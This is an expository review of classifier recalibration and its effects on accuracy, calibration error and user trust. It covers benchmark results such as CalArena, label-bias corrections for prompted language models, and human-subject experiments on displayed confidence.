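The grouping loss in the example is 0.3², or 0.09, because every case's true chance is 0.3 away from the average of 0.6. A grouping loss doesn't always lower accuracy. If the two halves had true chances of 55% and 65%, the positive class would be the better prediction for both, and telling them apart wouldn't improve accuracy.

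The variance alone therefore doesn't determine the lost accuracy, but it does limit it. When both kinds of mistake cost the same and $c$ is at least one half, the accuracy lost among cases with a given score lies between

$$2\,\bigl[\mathrm{GL} - (1 - c)(c - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr]_+ \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\mathrm{GL} + (c - \tfrac{1}{2})^2} - (c - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. For the 200 cases, the limits are 10% and about 22%, and the actual loss is 20%, or 40 cases. When the true rate is exactly 50%, any grouping loss costs some accuracy, because at least some of the cases must then be on the wrong side of the threshold.

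Neither recalibration nor a new threshold can recover this loss, because both use only the score. Recovering it requires a method that also uses the input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose dividing the inputs into regions and correcting the scores separately in each. Other options are fine-tuning the model and stacking, which means training a second model on the inputs and the original scores.

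They tested the theory on hate speech detection, using six pretrained language models, 14 datasets and nine correction methods. Five of these methods were recalibration methods, including Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. They measured the value of the decisions at 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%, each corresponding to a different ratio of costs. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about accuracy, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

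Estimates from the formula for the gain explained 88% of the variation in the actual gain from isotonic regression ($r^2 = 0.88$), whereas ECE and three other measures of calibration error were very poor predictors. An estimate based on the grouping loss explained about half of the variation in the further gain from methods that go beyond recalibration, while measures such as ECE and the Brier score explained at most a tenth.

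Isotonic regression gained more than the other four recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster. Fine-tuning and stacking gained still more, but stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that the gains from recalibration reach a limit and that further work on it often won't improve decisions. This fits their theory, but all their data come from one type of task and from models they applied to new datasets, where scores may well be worse calibrated than usual.

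### Proper scores and accuracy

Papers on calibration most often report the ECE, but some comparisons of recalibration methods, including *CalArena*, use a proper score instead. A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. For example, the Brier score is proper. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If she says 90%, it worsens to 0.25. Logarithmic loss (log loss), the cross-entropy used to fit temperatures, is also proper. It becomes infinite if the forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. Isotonic regression and binning can output exact zeros, so they often do very badly on log loss even when their Brier scores are good.

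Forecasts of 70% and 90% count the same for accuracy, because both predict rain. A proper score can therefore improve while accuracy falls. On the 832 two-class tabular experiments in *CalArena*, isotonic regression improved the average Brier score by 0.0023 while accuracy fell by 0.06 percentage points. *Structured Matrix Scaling* gives its main results in Brier score and log loss, which are proper scores and so don't show whether accuracy changed. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues also report the change in accuracy for every method.

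### Accuracy in the two-class benchmarks

Huang and colleagues write that many recalibration methods don't preserve the order of the classes and that this frequently lowers accuracy. *CalArena* is the best place to check this claim because it applies every method to the same stored predictions, so only the correction can change accuracy. Its two-class predictions come from TabRepo (classical models for tabular data), TabArena (newer models for tabular data) and a collection of image classifiers. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points. Beta calibration is a relative of Platt scaling with one more parameter.

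| Method | TabRepo (832 experiments) | TabArena (314) | Images (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on log odds | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| Beta calibration | +0.02 | +0.11 | +0.55 |
| Isotonic regression | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Binning, equal width | −0.13 | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| Binning, equal numbers | −0.57 | −0.23 | +0.69 |

Only two of the fifteen 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, both narrowly: the loss from bins with equal numbers of examples on TabRepo (−0.57 ± 0.48) and the gain from beta calibration on images (0.55 ± 0.49). For two classes, the average effect is too small to measure reliably in most cases, so the claim "frequently lowers accuracy" is too strong.

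Recalibration can change an individual classifier's accuracy even when the average change is small. The interval for isotonic regression on TabRepo is ±0.33 points with 104 datasets, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points between experiments. Some of that is noise from small test sets. Still, a single classifier's accuracy could easily change by a point, so it is worth measuring before and after recalibration.

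Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, trained 21 kinds of classifier on 30 two-class datasets and applied five recalibration methods, keeping the threshold at 50%. Four of the five raised accuracy on average, but the largest average gain was 0.008% in relative terms, which is less than one more correct prediction in 10,000 for a classifier with 85% accuracy. The methods had a much larger effect on the probabilities. Beta calibration lowered log loss by an average of 13.7%, and Venn–Abers prediction, which builds on isotonic regression, lowered it by 14.2%.

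Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration set out of the training data, which complicates the comparison with *CalArena*. Their corrected classifiers learned from fewer examples than the uncorrected ones, so their figure combines the effects of the correction and the smaller training set. The correction alone may have helped slightly more. They also used the TabArena datasets, which supply one of *CalArena*'s collections, so the two studies aren't independent. They ran no significance tests, but with effects this small, tests would hardly change the conclusion.

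The benefit also depended on the classifier. Some of the strongest models, including CatBoost, had better log loss without any correction. Recalibration generally improved linear discriminant analysis, a much older method. A classifier whose scores are already good has little to gain, but errors in estimating the correction can still harm it, as can the loss of training data in this design.

### Many classes and small calibration sets

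With more classes, the differences between methods become much larger. The next table gives *CalArena*'s changes in accuracy, again in percentage points, for problems with three or more classes. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, has its own column. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and binning use the one-against-the-rest approach.

| Method | TabRepo (520 experiments) | TabArena (84) | Images (20) | ImageNet (8) |
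|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on log odds | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.40 | −0.23 |
| Isotonic regression | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.16 | −1.01 |
| Binning, equal width | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.62 | −6.02 |
| Binning, equal numbers | −4.31 | −1.29 | −10.92 | −73.73 |
| Vector scaling | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.62 | −0.11 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.17 | −0.01 | −4.39 | too slow |
| Structured matrix scaling | +0.16 | +0.07 | +0.83 | too slow |

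Berta and colleagues used ten bins for each class, which explains the loss of almost 74 points. With 1,000 equally common classes, one image in 1,000 belongs to any given class, but the top bin for that class holds one image in ten. Even if the top bin contains every image of the class, only 1% of the images in the bin belong to it, so the corrected probability can't exceed 1%. The average image lands in the top bins of 100 classes, which all get nearly the same probability, so the classifier is close to guessing among them.

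Its ECE nevertheless improved by 2.8 points, presumably because its confidence was now about as low as its accuracy.

Isotonic regression chooses its steps from the data, which avoids the worst of this problem, but it must still estimate 1,000 separate curves, each from very few positive cases. Platt scaling needs only two parameters per class and loses less accuracy. Every one-against-the-rest method that *CalArena* tested on ImageNet lowered accuracy, so Huang and colleagues' warning is justified here.

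Matrix scaling uses all the probabilities together, as it should, but has too many parameters for most calibration sets. Berta and colleagues tested it in *Structured Matrix Scaling* on image classifiers with 10 and 100 classes. With 10 classes, plain matrix scaling lowered the log loss of all five networks by 0.08 to 0.20, roughly as much as other methods did. With 100 classes, it raised the log loss by 8 to 38. A uniform guess among 100 classes has a log loss of only 4.6, so the recalibrated networks must have been extremely confident in many wrong answers.

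Their remedy, structured matrix scaling, penalises complexity. It first fits a temperature, then lets each class have its own multiplier and offset and lets classes influence one another, but it penalises every such departure from plain temperature scaling. The penalty grows with the number of parameters and shrinks as the calibration set gets larger, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when there is little data and can make corrections specific to a class or a pair of classes when there is more.

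Berta and colleagues tested calibration methods on 1,365 tabular experiments (seven kinds of model, 65 datasets and three splits of each). Plain matrix scaling raised the average log loss by 0.064 and did harm on almost half of the datasets. Temperature scaling lowered the average log loss by 0.015 and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.021. When the datasets were grouped by number of classes and calibration set size, the results of plain matrix scaling varied widely between groups. Structured matrix scaling had the best average rank in every group.

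In *CalArena*'s 20 image experiments, plain matrix scaling lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, while the structured version raised it by 0.83 (95% interval ±0.48), the largest gain in the table. Vector scaling raised it by 0.62, so most of the improvement seems to come from correcting each class separately and only a little from the interactions between classes. The intervals for both gains are probably too narrow, because they treat the 20 experiments as independent although these cover only six datasets. The four researchers who ran the benchmark also invented structured matrix scaling, which came first in it, but they have published the predictions and the code, so others can check the result.

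The previous section's advice to prefer temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers is sound when the alternative is plain matrix scaling, but weaker when the alternative is structured matrix scaling. On ImageNet, where matrix methods were too slow to run, a structured form of vector scaling left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places and improved the Brier score about as much as temperature scaling did.

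## Correcting a language model's bias towards certain labels: recalibration meant to raise accuracy

The methods described so far are meant to correct a classifier's probabilities, and any change in accuracy is a side effect. Researchers who use language models as classifiers have developed other corrections, which are meant to raise accuracy by changing the predictions. They also call these corrections "calibration", although the model's confidence may or may not become more accurate.

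A language model can classify text without further training. The user writes a prompt that describes the task, usually gives a few labelled examples, and ends with the new text and a blank for its label. A program reads the probability that the model would continue the prompt with each label, such as "Positive" or "Negative", and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

### Label bias

The resulting predictions can depend heavily on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the text being classified. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave four labelled film reviews to the smallest version they tested of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and asked it to classify others. Changing only the order of the examples could raise accuracy from 54% to 93%.

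They traced the problem to a bias towards certain labels, whatever the input. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the examples, especially those near the end. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it predicted "Negative" for nearly 90% of a balanced set. It was also biased towards words that are common in ordinary text. In a collection with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies label length as another source of bias. A long label consists of several tokens (words or pieces of words), and each additional token multiplies the label's probability by another number below 1.

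The bias often simply shifts all the probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive, but a threshold of 68% instead of 50% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly. Finding the right threshold normally takes labelled data, and people who classify text by prompting a model usually have very little.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a way to measure the bias without labelled data. The practitioner keeps the prompt but replaces the text to be classified with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give every label the same probability. With one prompt containing two film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

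Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\tilde{p}_k(x) = \frac{p_k(x)\,/\,p_k(\varnothing)}{\sum_j p_j(x)\,/\,p_j(\varnothing)}$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability of label $k$ for text $x$, and $p_k(\varnothing)$ is its probability on the empty input. Suppose the model gives "Positive" and "Negative" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on the empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a review. Dividing the review's probabilities by the empty input's gives $0.6/0.7 = 0.86$ and $0.4/0.3 = 1.33$, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The prediction switches to "Negative" because "Positive" is less likely with the review than without it. With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold for "Positive" to 70%. With more labels, it is vector scaling with offsets only.

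The method averages the probabilities from three empty inputs because the choice of empty input affects accuracy. On film reviews, averaging raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.0%, but using only the word "the" as the empty input raised it to just 69.1%. If a label has almost no probability on the empty input, dividing by that tiny number can make the classifier choose that label every time. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) sets a minimum of $10^{-10}$ for the divisor, which prevents division by zero but still permits enormous corrections.

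The original gains were large. Without any examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 rose from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on the 14-topic collection. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues report 48 comparisons on classification tasks, covering six datasets, two model sizes and four numbers of examples. Accuracy rose in 43, stayed the same in one and fell in four, by at most 0.8 percentage points. But many of the classifiers were very inaccurate before correction. When the largest model already classified 95.6% of film reviews correctly, the correction lowered its accuracy to 95.3%.

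### Batch calibration

The method depends on the empty input being neutral, and for some tasks it isn't. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two match, and the model leans towards "yes". Contextual calibration then corrects for a preference that the model may not have on real inputs. On this task, it lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

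Batch calibration replaces the empty input with real ones. It averages the model's probabilities over a batch of $M$ unlabelled texts and divides by that average:

$$\tilde{p}_k(x) \propto \frac{p_k(x)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_k(x_i)}$$

About ten texts were enough for good results. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, across 13 language tasks with a few labelled examples in the prompt.

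| Model | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 81.1 |

Contextual calibration lowered accuracy on nine of the 13 tasks with the smaller model and on four with the larger one. Batch calibration was much more reliable, but it also lowered the larger model's accuracy on three tasks, by 1.6 to 3.0 points.

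Batch calibration can lower accuracy because it treats any difference between the labels' average probabilities as bias, although some labels may simply be more common. Suppose a perfectly calibrated spam filter gives 200 of 1,000 emails a 30% chance of being spam and the other 800 a 5% chance. It predicts "not spam" every time and is right about 900 of them. The average probability of spam is 10%, so batch calibration divides each email's probability of being spam by 0.1 and its probability of not being spam by 0.9, then rescales the two to sum to 1. The 30% becomes 79%, and the filter now flags all 200 of those emails, of which only 60 are spam. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, and the ECE rises from zero to about 0.32.

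Labelled data can limit this damage. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version with an adjustable strength, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction, and chose the strength that gave the highest accuracy on labelled examples. In the email example, that strength could be 0. On the 13 tasks with the smaller model, tuning the strength raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%.

### Correction for changed class frequencies

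The email example goes wrong because the correction aims for equal class frequencies. An older method makes its target frequencies explicit. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, considered classifiers trained on data whose class frequencies differed from those in actual use. Medical studies, for example, often recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

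Let $\pi_k$ be the frequency of class $k$ in the training data and $\pi'_k$ its frequency where the classifier will be used. If cases within each class look the same in both places, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probability:

$$p'_k(x) = \frac{p_k(x)\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j(x)\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

Suppose half of the training cases had a disease, but only 10% of a clinic's patients do. If the classifier gives a patient a 70% probability of disease, we can correct it by multiplying each label's probability by the label's frequency in the clinic divided by its frequency in training. This gives $0.7 \times 0.1/0.5 = 0.14$ for disease and $0.3 \times 0.9/0.5 = 0.54$ for no disease. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of disease is 21%, and the prediction changes from disease to no disease.

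If nobody knows the new frequencies, the method estimates them from unlabelled cases. It starts with the training frequencies, corrects every case with the formula, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as its next estimate. It repeats this until the estimate stops changing. The method is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. For the spam filter, if 10% of its training emails were also spam, the first estimate would already match the average, so the method would not change any of the probabilities.

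Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of cases from two classes in each of three medical datasets, then tested them where one class made up 20% of cases. The EM version raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. Using the true class frequencies would have given 78.3%, 79.1% and 92.6%, respectively. In a simulation where the frequencies hadn't changed, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues recommend using a statistical test to check for a change in frequencies before applying the correction.

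A prompted language model has no training frequencies for the task, so a practitioner has to estimate $\pi_k$ from the model's own outputs. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, show that contextual calibration is then a special case of the formula. The methods differ in what they use for the two sets of frequencies:

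| Method | Old frequencies $\pi_k$ | New frequencies $\pi'_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saerens and colleagues | Class shares in the training data | Known, or estimated by EM |
| Contextual calibration | Model's output on empty inputs | Equal |
| Batch calibration | Model's average output on a batch of texts | Equal |
| Estienne and colleagues | Model's average output on unlabelled texts | Equal, or supplied by the user |

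Being able to supply the new frequencies matters when some labels are much more common than others. In one of the tests by Estienne and colleagues, 28% of the questions ask for a description and only 2% ask about an abbreviation. Using GPT-2 XL, a small model that predates GPT-3, they found that a few dozen unlabelled texts were enough for their corrections to outperform contextual calibration and do about as well as a correction fitted with labels.

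All the corrections in the table multiply the model's probabilities, so they can't raise a probability of zero. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that the right label gets a probability of zero when a system with many labels first narrows them down to a shortlist that omits it. In a simulation, the EM estimate of the class frequencies also got worse as the shortlist missed the right group of labels more often.

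### Results on newer models

Recent studies still find label bias, though not always in the same direction. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They found that the models tended to avoid the labels of recent examples, whereas GPT-3 had tended to repeat them. A fixed correction based on GPT-3's bias would therefore have made these models worse.

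Tan and colleagues focused mainly on systems that choose different examples for each text, so the bias changes from text to text. Measuring it separately for each text takes a lot of computation, and contextual and batch calibration done this way sometimes made the model less accurate than it was without correction. Their own method trains a small network to predict the bias from how low a probability the model gave each example's label. Accuracy improved by an average of 4.59% on the smaller model and 3.54% on the larger one, and never fell. But the method needs labelled training data, which gives it an advantage over corrections that need none.

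*RBCorr* (2026) reports that batch calibration generally raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B more than contextual calibration did, as with PaLM 2. The paper's own correction raised it by similar amounts. Removing more bias evidently doesn't guarantee more correct answers, since that correction reduced label bias the most in nearly all cases, but batch calibration raised accuracy the most on questions with four choices.

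The corrections seem to transfer poorly to diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), applying this kind of correction during those rounds repaired only 4 of 96 test conditions.

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the strongest ones of 2026, partly because the corrections need the probability of every label, and commercial providers often reveal only some of them. Larger models may well have less label bias to remove, but the studies of small models can't show whether they do.

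### Whether the corrections also lower calibration error

If the old probabilities were right for the old class frequencies, and the user knows the new frequencies, the formula for changed frequencies gives the right probabilities for the new setting, which improves both calibration and accuracy. Either condition can fail. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the EM version needs a completely calibrated classifier to find the true frequencies. Temperature scaling may not provide one. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that, after temperature scaling on a set of ordinary photographs, the average predicted probabilities did not match the actual class frequencies, so the paper corrects this bias between classes before applying EM.

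For prompted models, the link between accuracy and calibration is weaker still. In the film review example, suppose half the reviews are positive, and the model gives "Positive" a probability of 80% on those and 60% on the negative ones. The uncorrected model predicts "Positive" every time and is right half the time, with an ECE of 0.40. Dividing the two labels' probabilities by 0.7 and 0.3 makes every prediction right, but the confidence is now only 63% on positive reviews and 61% on negative ones. Accuracy has doubled, but the ECE has only fallen to 0.38.

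Real language models are more often too confident, and the correction does little about that. With the same divisors, it changes a 99% probability of "Positive" to 98% and a 99% probability of "Negative" to 99.6%. If the model is right only 80% of the time when it is this confident, it remains badly overconfident and still needs temperature scaling.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their goal differed from matching confidence to accuracy. Their main results, like those of Zhou and colleagues, concern only accuracy. Estienne and colleagues measured both the error rate and the cross-entropy, but cross-entropy doesn't isolate calibration. *TriCalRAG* (2026), which tests contextual and batch calibration on diagnosing computer faults, warns that its main measure, the share of positive predictions, doesn't measure calibration.

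Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) provide a more direct test in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*. They tested a related bias correction that leaves out each example in the prompt in turn and checks which label the model predicts for it. On Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the correction raised the average ECE over eight datasets from 25.7% to 27.8%. The ECE rose on six datasets, by only 0.1 points on one of them, and fell on two. Temperature scaling, fitted on the model's predictions for the examples in the same prompt, lowered the average to 9.1%. Dhar and colleagues did not test contextual or batch calibration, and their main results do not include the correction's effect on accuracy. They report the bias correction for only one model because it took a lot of computation and had shown no gains in small pilot tests.

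A practitioner can combine the two kinds of correction by first correcting the label bias to improve the predictions, and then fitting a temperature to the result. Fitting the temperature keeps any gain in accuracy from the first step. It needs some labelled data, but this can come from the examples already in the prompt, as it did for Dhar and colleagues.

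## Rain forecasts and loan decisions: a direct test of recalibration on users

Nizri and colleagues tested how recalibration affects trust by showing some people a classifier's original probabilities and others the corrected ones. In two experiments, a total of 325 participants planned around rain forecasts or decided on loans. Recalibration alone had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the classifier, and almost none on how closely their decisions followed its predictions. But the original classifiers were only slightly miscalibrated, and each version had only 30 or 35 users, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

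### Earlier experiments on displayed confidence

Two earlier experiments show how people respond to confidence scores in general. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to use eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first made their own prediction and then chose between it and a classifier's. Half of them also saw the classifier's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

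Participants switched to the classifier about equally often regardless of its confidence when they didn't have the scores, but more often when its confidence was above 80% if they did. So the scores helped them judge when to trust the classifier, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing the participants' errors with the classifier's. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the classifier 75%. Cases where the classifier had low confidence were also hard for people, who on average did worse than the classifier at every confidence level. A low score correctly indicated that the classifier's answer was less reliable, but the participant's own answer was no better. When confidence was high, the two seldom disagreed, so following the classifier more often changed few answers. Confidence might help more when people know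 something the classifier doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from one classifier, but its accuracy was still 83%, compared with 84% for the full version, so knowing marital status gave the participants little advantage.

Both classifiers were already well calibrated, so the experiment compares showing confidence with hiding it and can't test what happens when the confidence numbers are wrong.

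*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) directly varied a classifier's confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy between groups of users. Its 1,224 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Everyone made 20 predictions with the classifier's help, learned how many of the 20 it had got right, and then made 20 more. The classifier's confidence was always between 50% and 80% for some groups and always between 80% and 100% for the others. Its stated accuracy on past data was 60% or 90%, and its observed accuracy on the first 20 cases was 55% or 95%. For the second 20 cases, all groups saw the same predicted outcomes. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the higher level of each of the three raised four measures in this second half.

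| Measure | Confidence | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the predictions | no clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching after a disagreement | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | no clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Higher confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but it didn't make them follow the predictions more often or report more trust. The effect on belief may be partly an artefact, because participants stated their belief on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the confidence they had just seen and may have started from that number. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate.

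Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment also tests indirectly whether calibration affects trust. Confidence above 80% is reasonable for a classifier that has just got 95% of its cases right, but far too high for one that got 55% right. If people cared whether confidence matched accuracy, the effect of confidence on trust would depend on the accuracy they observed. Rechkemmer and Yin report no meaningful interaction between confidence and observed accuracy on any of the four measures. Recalibration usually changes confidence by much less than this experiment did, so its effect on reported trust is probably small.

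### The classifiers and the five versions

Nizri and colleagues trained one neural network to predict next-day rain from Australian weather records and another to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. They then compared several recalibration methods.

| Correction | Rain: accuracy | Rain: ECE | Loans: accuracy | Loans: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 0.089 | 80.5% | 0.064 |
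| Platt scaling | 79.6% | 0.038 | 80.4% | 0.025 |
| Isotonic regression | 79.7% | 0.008 | 80.6% | 0.006 |
| Binning | 79.3% | 0.009 | 80.4% | 0.007 |

They chose isotonic regression, which removed about 91% of the ECE in both tasks. Accuracy rose by 0.26 percentage points for rain, a net gain of about 37 correct predictions on a test set of about 14,500 days, and by 0.06 points for loans, a net gain of about 15 on a test set of about 25,500. Changes this small are typical of two-class problems, and they meant that participants in different groups received almost equally accurate advice. Participants saw only the probability, not a separate prediction of "rain" or "no rain", so they would hardly have noticed a change from 49% to 51%.

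Each participant used one of five versions of the system:

- the network's original probabilities
- the probabilities after isotonic regression
- the original probabilities with a further correction based on prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks
- the probabilities after both isotonic regression and the prospect-theory correction
- a random version, which showed the same kind of numbers as the doubly corrected one but drew the outcomes at random.

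The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw 20 cases and learned the real outcome after each one. In the rain task, with 30 people per version, they saw only the chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, with 35 per version, they read about the borrower and rated how likely they would be to approve the loan. They then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. After every case in both tasks, participants had to recall the prediction and the outcome, which kept them from clicking through without reading. They then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

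### The prospect-theory correction

Nizri and colleagues suspected that calibrated numbers might fail to influence people because people don't take probabilities at face value. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions and large ones too little. A standard formula for the weight of a stated probability $p$ is

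$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the weight equals the probability, and smaller values of $\gamma$ mean more distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, the estimate for US respondents in *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2017), which covered 53 countries. With this value, a stated probability of 90% gets a weight of about 79%.

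The correction works backwards. If people treat 90% as if it were about 80%, the system should show 90% when the true chance is 80%. This requires the inverse of $w$, which has no simple formula, so Nizri and colleagues approximated it by replacing the exponent $\gamma$ in the three places where it acts on a probability with $1/\gamma$:

$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

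The table works out both formulas for several probabilities.

| Calibrated probability | Weight if shown unchanged | Number shown after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% | 99.8% |

Nizri and colleagues report that the approximation is off by less than one percentage point on average, but it is less accurate for high probabilities. For 80%, it gives 94%, while the exact inverse is about 91%. For probabilities above about 91%, the formula gives slightly more than 100%, which the display presumably rounded down. The result also depends on which event the prediction is about. If the chance of rain is 80%, the correction shows 94% for rain but would show 13% for dry weather, and the two don't add to 100%.

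The corrected numbers are no longer calibrated. For forecasts spread evenly from 10% to 90%, the shown number differs from the calibrated one by about 8 percentage points on average, roughly as much error as isotonic regression had removed from the rain forecasts. Nizri and colleagues accept this because they want a number that people will treat as the right one. Their success depends on $\gamma$, which varies between people and situations. Kahneman and Tversky's estimate for gains was 0.61, at which a stated 90% would count for only 71%. Researchers also estimate $\gamma$ from choices between gambles, so it describes how much weight people give a probability when deciding, which may differ from how likely they think the event is. Nizri and colleagues list their general-purpose $\gamma$ as a limitation and plan to estimate it for particular tasks.

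### Trust and agreement with the predictions

The random version got the lowest trust ratings in both tasks. Nizri and colleagues found no significant difference in trust among the other four versions. They also compared ratings after the first and last cases to see whether trust changed with experience, and again found no significant difference.

As a second measure, they correlated each participant's ratings of what they would do with the system's predictions, then averaged the correlations within each group. They expected this to reveal trust that people find hard to put into words. Isotonic regression alone raised the correlation marginally in the rain task and lowered it slightly in the loan task.

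The version with both corrections had the highest correlation in both tasks. The correlation was significantly higher than in every other version, except that in the loan task it did not differ significantly from that of the version that applied the prospect-theory correction to the original probabilities. The main text of the 2026 conference abstract by Nizri and colleagues makes a more cautious claim, reporting significant differences only from the versions without the prospect-theory correction.

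The exception matters because these two versions differ only in whether isotonic regression came first, so comparing them is a second test of recalibration. In the rain task, recalibration did make a significant difference. "Calibration alone" had little effect on the correlation, but calibration may have mattered once the numbers were also more extreme. That interaction would be odd, and it appeared in only one of two tasks. Nizri and colleagues also apparently tested all ten pairwise comparisons of the five versions at the 5% level for each measure, without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this result calls for some caution.

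### A small correction and few participants

The rain network's confidence was off by only about 9 points on average, so a participant might have seen 85% instead of 76%. One step on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much" corresponds to 25 points of probability, so even someone who took every number literally would often have given the same rating either way.

Participants also could not have learned from experience that the original numbers were wrong. If all of the rain network's error was overconfidence, its numbers overstated its correct predictions by about 1.8 in 20. At a true accuracy of 80%, the number of correct predictions in 20 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a participant would have needed many more cases to notice the error. The loan network's error was even smaller. If people base trust mainly on observed accuracy, as they did in Rechkemmer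 and Yin's experiment, the original and recalibrated versions should have seemed equally trustworthy.

The groups were also small, with 30 people in each, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. In Rechkemmer and Yin's groups with the less accurate classifier, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised trust by 0.37 standard deviations before participants knew how well the classifier had done. Nizri and colleagues would have missed an effect of that size more than two times out of three. Even if two groups of 30 had exactly the same average trust, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would extend about half a standard deviation in each direction.

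The random version was rated lowest, so the ratings could evidently reflect a large difference. But its forecasts were unrelated to the weather, which made it very easy to distinguish from the others. Given these experiments, mild recalibration is unlikely to have a large effect on trust, but it may have a small or moderate one.

### What the correlation measures

Nizri and colleagues interpret the higher correlation as a sign of higher trust. Correlation is closer to a measure of reliance, and an imperfect one, because it can rise simply when the displayed numbers are further apart.

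Suppose half of the forecasts are 20% and half are 80%, and people's ratings equal the forecast they see plus random variation with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The correlation between forecasts and ratings is then 0.71. The prospect-theory correction changes the two forecasts to 13% and 94%. If people respond exactly as before, the correlation rises to 0.80. They trust the system no more than they did, and the correlation rises only because the difference between the forecasts is now larger relative to the random variation.

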